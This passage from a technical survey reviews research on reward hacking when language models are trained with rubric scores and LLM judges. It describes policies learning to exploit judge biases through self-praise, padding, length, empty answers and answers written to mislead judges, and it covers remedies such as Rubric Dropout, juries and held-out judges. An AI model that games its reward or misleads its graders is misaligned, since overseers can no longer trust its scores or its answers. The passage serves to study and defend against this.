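Hacking generally began earlier when the feature accompanied good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy picks up such a feature while learning to answer well. Self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, took longest to appear but did the most damage. Six runs are too few to establish the relationship firmly, and the odds ratio doesn't show how common a feature was initially.

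Hacking began earlier when the bonus was larger. For the particular words feature on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Once hacking began, the feature usually spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because Qwen3-4B had trouble producing it. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

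Another LLM judge may not detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, and the one trained without any bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same features.

Adding an artificial bonus while keeping the rest of the set-up the same shows that a bias in the reward can cause hacking, but not how quickly a policy would exploit a natural bias. A bonus of half the clean scale, added whenever the feature appears, is probably larger and more consistent than most natural preferences, which also come mixed together. The clean judge isn't free of bias either. When two of the researchers graded a sample of answers, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095. The next section covers experiments with the natural errors of rubric judges,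 which provide some of the missing evidence on natural biases.

### Which natural flaws a policy finds

Lyu and colleagues studied flaws that judges already had. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with seven judges that compared its answers with a reference. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each kind of empty or manipulative answer and how often the judge accepted it. The product of these and the number of answers per step gives a flaw's exposure:

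exposure = answers per step × share with the flaw × share of those accepted

Suppose a judge accepts one flaw 90% of the time, but the flaw appears in only 0.3% of answers. With 256 answers per training step, the judge rewards about 0.7 answers with that flaw per step. If a second flaw appears in 4% of answers and the judge accepts it 40% of the time, the judge rewards about 4 answers with that flaw per step, so the policy should learn to exploit the second flaw first.

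The policy rarely produced any of the flaws on its own, and runs that started without further training on them showed no hacking in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on examples of the flaws before most runs. Hacking then occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

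All the hacking occurred on hard prompts. If a judge accepts 2 answers in a group of 8, each accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.73, but if it accepts 6, each gets 0.58. A fake answer therefore gains more when few real answers succeed.

Blocking one flaw gave little protection. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the flaw the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another flaw instead, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

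Length and style biases may be easier for a policy to find than these flaws. A policy almost never answers with a single bracket, but some of its answers are already longer or more heavily formatted than others, so a judge biased toward length or formatting can reward those answers from the first training step.

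## Do rubric rewards hold up under training?

Rubric rewards hold up only partly under training. Policies trained on them often do better than policies trained on a judge's overall score, but with longer training they learn to exploit the judge's mistakes and the gaps in the rubric. A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes to exploit, but it can't penalize faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

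### Gains over a single overall score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, a stronger model wrote a rubric from a reference answer. Training worked best when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. Policies trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than policies whose judge scored from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

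A smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference:

| What the judge used to set the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

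A reference or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference added 12. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained policies on HealthBench, so some of the gain may come from answers that exploit its errors. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this problem.

Removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, which may be an early sign of trouble. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make.

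In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used checklists to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow instructions better. The model wrote two answers to each instruction. A larger Qwen model, acting as judge, scored each answer 25 times on every checklist item, and the researchers averaged the scores. Programs also checked items such as required keywords. The researchers then trained the smaller model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

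Checklists were the only reward that improved the model on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, training with checklists raised the share of cases in which the model met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it from 71.4% to 70.3%.

This is weak evidence about long training, because the model wrote all the answers before training began and so couldn't try new ones and learn which the judge overrated. Even so, in early experiments it sometimes wrote an overview of the requested answer instead of the answer itself. In response, Viswanathan and colleagues added an item to every checklist requiring the response to answer directly, without off-topic material.

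### When the judge credits too much

Mahmoud and colleagues gave the policy that chance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. Three held-out judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy during training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of these three on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

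Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They then measured the share of these, by weight, that all three held-out judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15% to 21% | stayed at 19% to 28% |

These are shares of new credits only. If the judge credits 20 new criteria of equal weight between two checks, a rate of 65% means 13 of them are undeserved, even if most of the older credits are sound. The rate may rise partly because the policy runs out of criteria it can easily meet. But a credit counts as undeserved only if all three held-out judges reject it, so the true rate could be higher.

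The policy's quality also declined later in training. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better under GPT-4o-mini, as the share of new credits that were undeserved again rose by about 25 points.

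A modest difference in judge accuracy was enough to produce these different outcomes. Against experts' labels, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of about 0.80 in both medicine and science, similar to the held-out judges. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds of judge error:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. For example, the criterion asks for a dose and a daily maximum, and the answer gives only the dose.
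- In 35%, the judge filled in something that the answer didn't state. The criterion asks for a warning that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and the answer only advises asking a doctor first.
- In 29%, the judge matched too loosely, usually by passing an answer that was merely on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed during training. The policy seems to have written more of the answers that judges already tended to overrate, rather than finding a new way to exploit the judges.

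### When the rubric leaves things out

A policy can also raise its score by meeting the criteria while getting worse at everything else. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the base model on 500 prompts. When the three held-out judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges didn't have it, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they gave these average ratings, from 1 to 7:

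| | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 5.76 | 4.91 |
| Trained policy | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to avoiding errors and unwanted content. During training, the policy's score on the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. This doesn't prove that the weights caused the damage, because the researchers didn't train another policy on rubrics with more penalties.

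The prompt also steered the judges without the rubric. It told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a shorter, accurate answer above one that lists many items but gets several wrong. This may have helped the base model.

Judge quality still mattered. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and by 0.95 points when GPT-OSS-120B was. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The smaller declines with GPT-OSS-120B reflect both the gaps in the rubrics and the errors this judge still makes.

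*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal with Qwen3-4B. Training raised the model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

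The harm depended on the subject. Two judges working without a rubric both preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine and the trained model's in writing and dialogue, but they disagreed about science.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the loss to adding up points across criteria, which lets an answer make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easy ones. Under the earlier rubric for a feverish baby, an answer that never mentions a doctor can still earn 6 of the 16 points for explaining how to take a temperature and saying to keep feeding the baby. The researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. This recovered a third of the loss without changing the wording of any criterion. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it.

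The full method, ProRubric, also cancels a group's points if the answer does something specific that defeats the group's purpose, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

A developer can check for this weakness before training by editing answers and rescoring them. In a test on 300 clinical cases, naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the ordinary rubric reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

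### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three held-out judges throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a warning signal that needs no judge:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability that the policy assigns to each token of those answers, with the rubric still in the prompt.
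3. Remove the rubric and calculate the average again for the same answers.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy would be about as likely to write these answers without seeing the rubric.

Answers the policy writes with the rubric in its prompt make a useful target because they score much higher than those it writes without it. In medicine, the held-out judges gave the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. If the policy is learning to meet the criteria without seeing them, this gap should shrink toward zero. If the gap stops shrinking while the training judge's score keeps rising, the policy is probably learning to exploit that judge.

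Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the held-out judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in those scores. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

This signal can't detect omissions, because its target is an answer written to satisfy the same rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the base model.

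### Scoring on part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reward harder to exploit by changing which criteria count at each step. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on prompts from other datasets.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's held-out score on difficult HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same policy rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, the held-out score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

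Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, but always keeps at least three. The judge still checks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls. A policy that has learned a shortcut for satisfying one criterion is rewarded for it only some of the time.

GRPO compares the answers to a prompt with one another, so they all share the same random selection of criteria, called a mask. Suppose two identical answers both meet criteria 1 and 2 but fail 3 and 4. If only 1 and 2 counted toward one answer's reward, and only 3 and 4 toward the other's, the answers would score 1 and 0. With a shared mask, they always score the same.

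On average, dropout only shrinks an answer's lead over its group, which GRPO's normalization largely reverses. The important effect is on how much that lead varies. If dropout removes each criterion independently with probability f, then before normalization

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of (lead on each criterion)²

If f = 0.5 and an answer leads its group by 4 points, the variance is 0.25 × 16 = 4 when the whole lead comes from one criterion, and 0.25 × 4 = 1 when the answer leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. The training signal is therefore noisier when an answer's lead depends on one criterion than when it is spread across several. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

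The table shows average held-out scores from steps 400 to 600, with no dropout, 30% and 50%:

| Policy size | Medicine: none / 30% / 50% | Science: none / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Most of these figures come from a single training run, and the medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. When the 4-billion-parameter medical policy was trained a second time with 50% dropout, it scored 23.1, about the same as with no dropout, compared with 26.2 in the first run. The largest science gains are more convincing.

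Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the largest policy with 50% dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given 31.2%, more than the 30.1% that the dropout run averaged later. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop training.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing, independent 50% dropout removes both only 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. In the main comparisons it added another 0.8 to 2.8 points, though these gains are also within the variation between runs.

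### Flaws in rubrics that models write

Dropout can't supply a missing criterion, since any subset of an incomplete rubric is also incomplete. It also can't correct a wrong criterion, such as the one that gave full marks for putting the chance that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 at 0.0%.

On the 45 hardest tasks in the study by Qin and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 wrote unsupported answers that scored at least as high as an honest answer on 36% to 98% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. It never managed this against rubrics based on the researchers' own lists of permitted and forbidden claims. That result isn't an independent test, because the same lists determined which answers counted as unsupported.

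In 60 cases, replacing one Claude judge with another never changed whether an attack succeeded, although only 10 of those cases involved an unsupported answer. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the share of rubrics on which attacks succeeded from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

A strong model that could see the rubric wrote these attacks to maximize its score. In a gentler test, a model wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks without seeing the rubric. An honest answer scored highest on 13 tasks, and the other 5 had no honest answers. A policy's answers at the start of training are more like those in the gentler test, but they may become more like the attacks as training makes high-scoring answers more common. Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their results don't show how quickly that would happen.

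### Which remedy fits which fault

To find out whether the judge or the rubric is at fault, a developer can have a stronger judge apply the same rubric. If the trained policy's gains shrink sharply, the training judge was crediting criteria that the answers didn't meet. The developer can then have the stronger judge compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's, without using the rubric. If it prefers the original model's answers, the rubric probably leaves out something important or gives it too little weight.

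| Fault | Remedies that address it |
|---|---|
| The judge credits unmet criteria | A more accurate judge, one requirement per criterion, quotations from the answer, Rubric Dropout, earlier stopping |
| The rubric omits a criterion or gets one wrong | Penalties for errors and padding, expert review, attacking and repairing the rubric before training |
| Easy points make up for a missing essential | Groups of criteria that the answer must meet together |

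*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earn high scores partly by claiming to be correct. When regrading them, its judge must ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion it credits. Requiring quotations should help when the judge would otherwise credit something the answer doesn't contain, but the judge can still quote a passage that is on topic and doesn't meet the criterion.

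*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for omissions in a rubric before training. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the answer no longer gets full marks. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The revised rubric would check the location too.

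After up to seven rounds of finding and repairing flaws, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can repair only the flaws that the attacking model finds, and a policy may find others during training.

*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise the rubric criteria during training. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on some parts of a rubric fall while the total rises. They compare answers with each other on each part separately, so that a large gain on one part is less likely to hide a loss on another. They also use overall preference judgments to infer qualities that the rubric omits.

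## Do juries, references and confidence weighting hold up under training?

Juries and reference answers have improved policies in short training runs, but neither stops a policy from exploiting errors all the judges share. Confidence weighting beat the best single judge only when the researchers also removed answers the judges disagreed on.

### Ensembles of learned reward models

Early experiments with several graders in training used ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models trained on human preferences. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed, and compared three ways of combining their scores:

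- Averaging uses the mean of the scores.
- Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score.
- Penalizing disagreement uses the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the developer chooses λ.

Suppose three models score three answers from 0 to 1, and λ is 2:

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
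| Fools two models | 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Fools all three | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Averaging ranks the answer that fools two judges above the sound one. Taking the minimum and applying the penalty both correct that mistake, but every method gives the highest reward to the answer that fools all three. Taking the minimum also works only if the judges score on a common scale. If one judge is much stricter than the others, its score is nearly always the lowest, so the other judges rarely affect the reward.

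Coste and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO, and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. With a single reward model, the policy's training reward kept rising while its score from the larger model fell. Taking the minimum score across several reward models, or penalizing variance among their scores, reduced this problem but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the policy's final score.

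Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after using real human preferences, though they found that ensembles helped. When reward models picked the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time with one reward model and 90% with the average of five. Ensembles worked better when their models differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in their final training. More cautious ways of combining scores had little advantage over the mean.

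However, policies trained with reinforcement learning exploited errors that all five models made. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the policy toward answers unlike any in the preference data, and that the reward models can all be wrong about such answers in the same direction.

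### RaRE: two judges and a rubric

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, applied the idea to prompted judges. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the medical and science prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*, again with a judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one score. Changing only the judge, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to GPT-4o-mini, raised the policy's HealthBench score from 0.296 to 0.339. The untrained model scored 0.257.

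Their method, RaRE, uses two judges and has two parts. The first is confidence weighting. Each judge rates the answer from 1 to 5, and RaRE reads the probability p(k) of each rating k. It then calculates the expected score E, the variance V and a weight c:

E = sum of k × p(k)

V = sum of (k − E)² × p(k)

c = 1 / (1 + V)

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / [5 × (c₁ + c₂)]

If one judge is certain of a 4, its variance is 0 and its weight is 1. If the other is split evenly between 2 and 4, its expected score is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The weighted average is (4 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average, and the reward is 0.73. When both judges are nearly certain of their ratings, as judges often are, the weights are almost equal and the result is close to a plain average of the expected scores.

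The second part drops answers on which the judges disagree too much. On a scale with L points,

disagreement = (higher rating − lower rating) / (L − 1)

If the judges' disagreement about an answer exceeds a threshold τ, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers in its group. With τ = 0.30 on a 5-point scale, this happens when the ratings are more than 1.2 points apart. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the judges disagree too much about the last one. Its reward becomes 0.6, the mean of the other three. Its advantage falls from 1.17 to 0, so the policy learns nothing from it.

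The table shows HealthBench scores from GPT-4o-mini, the main evaluator, and from GLM-5.3-Flash, which regraded some of the same answers and was not used in training.

| Reward | Training judges | GPT-4o-mini's grade | GLM-5.3-Flash's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| One judge | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| One judge | GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
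| Average | Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 | – |
| Average with dropping | Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| Confidence weighting | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | 0.330 | – |
| Confidence weighting with dropping | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Averaging the judgments of Gemini and DeepSeek gave a result between those of the two judges alone. Dropping disputed answers raised it above both. Confidence weighting required a different pair of judges, because Gemini's interface doesn't return token probabilities. It beat the single judges only when combined with dropping disputed answers.

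Judging one training run cost $4.46 with the full method, compared with $18.42 with GPT-4o as the only judge, and RaRE's policy scored higher with both evaluators.

### How solid are RaRE's gains?

GPT-4o-mini's grades are a weak test of the best run, because the same model supplied part of that run's reward. When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the answers, the full method stayed in first place, 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek alone, but the averaged jury with dropping fell behind DeepSeek.

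It is also unclear which part of the method produced the gain. When DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave whole-number ratings and disputed answers were dropped, the trained policy scored 0.295, lower than with either judge alone. In another run, GPT-4o-mini supplied the whole reward and DeepSeek only helped decide which answers to drop. That policy scored 0.342, about the same as with GPT-4o-mini alone.

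Some of these differences may be due to chance. The HealthBench scores have error margins of about 0.01, but these come from resampling the results and don't include variation between training runs. The tests of different thresholds suggest that this variation is large. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the policy trained with Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314 with no dropping, 0.330 when RaRE dropped 5% of answers and 0.273 when it dropped 2%. Dropping so few answers is unlikely to explain the fall to 0.273.

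The result on GPQA Diamond is weaker still. Over five training runs, policies trained with RaRE averaged 41.2% accuracy, and those trained with the best single judge averaged 40.6%. The test set was half of the benchmark's 198 questions, so the lead is less than one question. Liu, Harrington and colleagues report that it isn't statistically significant. They also tested one policy per method on all 198 questions, with the answer choices in ten different orders. RaRE's policy averaged 39.3% and the best single-judge policies averaged 38.4%, with overlapping margins of error.

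RaRE's measure of disagreement also reflects differences in how strictly the judges rate. In four later runs with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RaRE dropped 25% of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of those higher than DeepSeek had. If one judge always rated answers 1.5 points higher than the other, RaRE would drop every answer, even though both judges ranked them identically. Centering each judge's ratings within the group before comparing them might avoid this.

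Dropping an answer can also discard a correct judgment. One rubric required the answer to say that a doctor should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The policy's answer was that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. DeepSeek applied the rubric correctly, but because the answer was dropped, training didn't discourage the policy from repeating it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the same could happen when only one judge detects a safety problem.

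Finally, RaRE's runs may have ended before the policies had much chance to exploit the jury. Each run lasted only 100 steps, while the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini began to decline after about step 200, though steps aren't directly comparable between experiments.

### Answers still get longer

Training on rubric scores made answers much longer with every judge in the length comparison. The untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. After training, the average was 3,016 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3,869 with GPT-4o-mini, 4,260 with DeepSeek and 4,742 with gpt-oss-120b.

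In the GPT-4o-mini run, an explicit length penalty reduced the average answer length to 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Some of that improvement may come from the test's limit of about 1,024 tokens, which 43% of answers reached without the penalty and almost none with it.

The limit on answer length affects the score. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the policy's answers reached the limit and the score was 0.208. The same method scored 0.322 on the full test, which allowed answers eight times as long.

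A length penalty doesn't depend on the judges' judgments, so it still works when every judge prefers long answers. It penalizes useful detail as well as padding, though, so a developer has to set it carefully. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested it with a single judge. For the jury of Gemini and DeepSeek, they instead tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. LoRA made the answers shorter but lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.295.

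### Training with reference answers

Shi and colleagues also tested whether their reference prompt, which had made judges more accurate, produces better models when it supplies the training signal. They started with two small models and 60,000 instructions, for which DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers at a cost of about $40. The procedure was:

1. Train the small model to imitate the references.
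2. Have it write five new answers to each instruction.
3. Use the same small model as the judge to compare all ten pairs, either with or without the reference.
4. Train the model to prefer the best of its five answers to the worst.

The table shows scores on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, and on Arena-Hard. In the last row, ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference labels, replaces self-judging.

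| Training | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Adding references to self-judging raised scores by 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest gain, on Arena-Hard with Qwen, is within the margin of error. Self-judging without references accounted for most of the improvement over imitation. References helped a lot in coding and mathematics but less consistently in creative tasks, which fits the earlier finding that they work best when a question has one right answer.

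The judge did more than reward resemblance to the reference. Llama scored only 56.4 on AlpacaEval when the training signal was ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference. References from the weaker GPT-4o-mini also helped, although the gain on AlpacaEval shrank to 1.8 points.

LLM judges grade both benchmarks, so the scores may reflect preferences the judges share with the small models. Each model wrote its answers before the preference training began, as in the checklist experiment, so the results provide little evidence about reward hacking.

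### References don't prevent false credit

A policy that keeps writing new answers during training can find a judge's errors even when the judge has the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many reference-based judges sometimes pass very short answers with no content. They discovered the problem when a training run collapsed and the policy wrote almost nothing but such answers.

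The usual measures did not predict this. The judge in that run, Qwen2.5-72B, had a kappa of 0.88 with human graders on ordinary answers. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between accuracy and exploitation when they trained the same starting policies with two different judges. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard prompts and the less accurate one in only one run. Because the policies had already been fine-tuned on flawed answers, these rates don't show how often exploitation would occur in ordinary training.

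Combining step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote of five verdicts didn't reliably fix the problem. It helped Qwen2.5-72B on some datasets, but made the smaller Qwen2.5-7B about three times as likely to pass empty answers overall. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better in mathematics, where a judge can often compare the answer with the reference directly, but other tasks are harder to judge without the question. Testing a judge on empty and irrelevant answers before training takes little effort, and these results suggest that developers should do it even when the judge agrees closely with people.

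### Why agreement can't expose a shared bias

A jury can't detect a bias that all its members have, because the bias cancels when one compares their scores. Let s be a bonus that both judges give an answer, and let u₁ and u₂ be the errors specific to each judge. The two scores and their difference are

Judge 1: quality + s + u₁

Judge 2: quality + s + u₂

Difference: u₁ − u₂

The difference doesn't contain s, so the judges can agree perfectly no matter how large s is. Taking the minimum or penalizing the variance leaves s in the reward, just as averaging does.

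If both judges overrate a padded answer by the same amount, their ratings agree, so RaRE keeps the answer and can reward it more than a better plain one. Confidence weighting doesn't help, because a judge can prefer the padded answer with full confidence. Dropping answers on which the judges disagree could even make the problem worse, by removing some good answers while keeping bad ones that both judges overrate.

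*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a study of judges in Indian languages, makes the same point about evaluation. Models with similar training can agree closely while all missing something people care about, and combining their scores brings the result closer to the models' shared preference.

### Keeping a judge out of training

A developer should keep at least one judge out of the jury and use it only to check the policy, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their three held-out judges. A judge that supplied part of the reward has shaped the policy's answers, so its high scores are weaker evidence of quality.

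The regraded HealthBench scores suggest how much the choice of grader can matter. Changing the grader from GPT-4o-mini to GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the scores of the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o by 3.1 and 5.1 points. The policies trained with DeepSeek and Gemini lost only 0.7 and 1.2 points. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar result with reward models, where an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the ensemble showed less reward hacking than a prompted model that had never seen the data.

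A developer with three good judges is probably better off training with two and holding out the third than putting all three in the jury. Judges share so many errors that a third member adds few effective votes, and without a held-out judge the developer has no outside check. The developer should also avoid tuning the drop threshold or other settings to the held-out judge's scores, since that gradually makes the judge part of training.

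A held-out judge from a different company is a sensible choice, but it may not be very independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested on RewardBench, errors correlated about as strongly across companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). Changing the type of judge may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a classifier built for making decisions.

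A policy can even fool judges that never supplied its reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to label examples and trained smaller judges on those labels. Policies trained with judges that did not reason learned to exploit them, and gpt-oss-120b's scores for those policies eventually fell, even though the reward was an expected score. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, but they had learned to write answers that misled the judges instead of helping the user. These answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which had taken no part in training, and one small policy ranked above several frontier models in Arena-Hard's creative writing section.

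A low score from a held-out judge is therefore a useful warning, but a high score doesn't rule out a shared error. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the mistakes that judges share. For a training run, people should label answers from the trained policy, including some that every judge scored highly, where the jury's agreement could hide a shared mistake.
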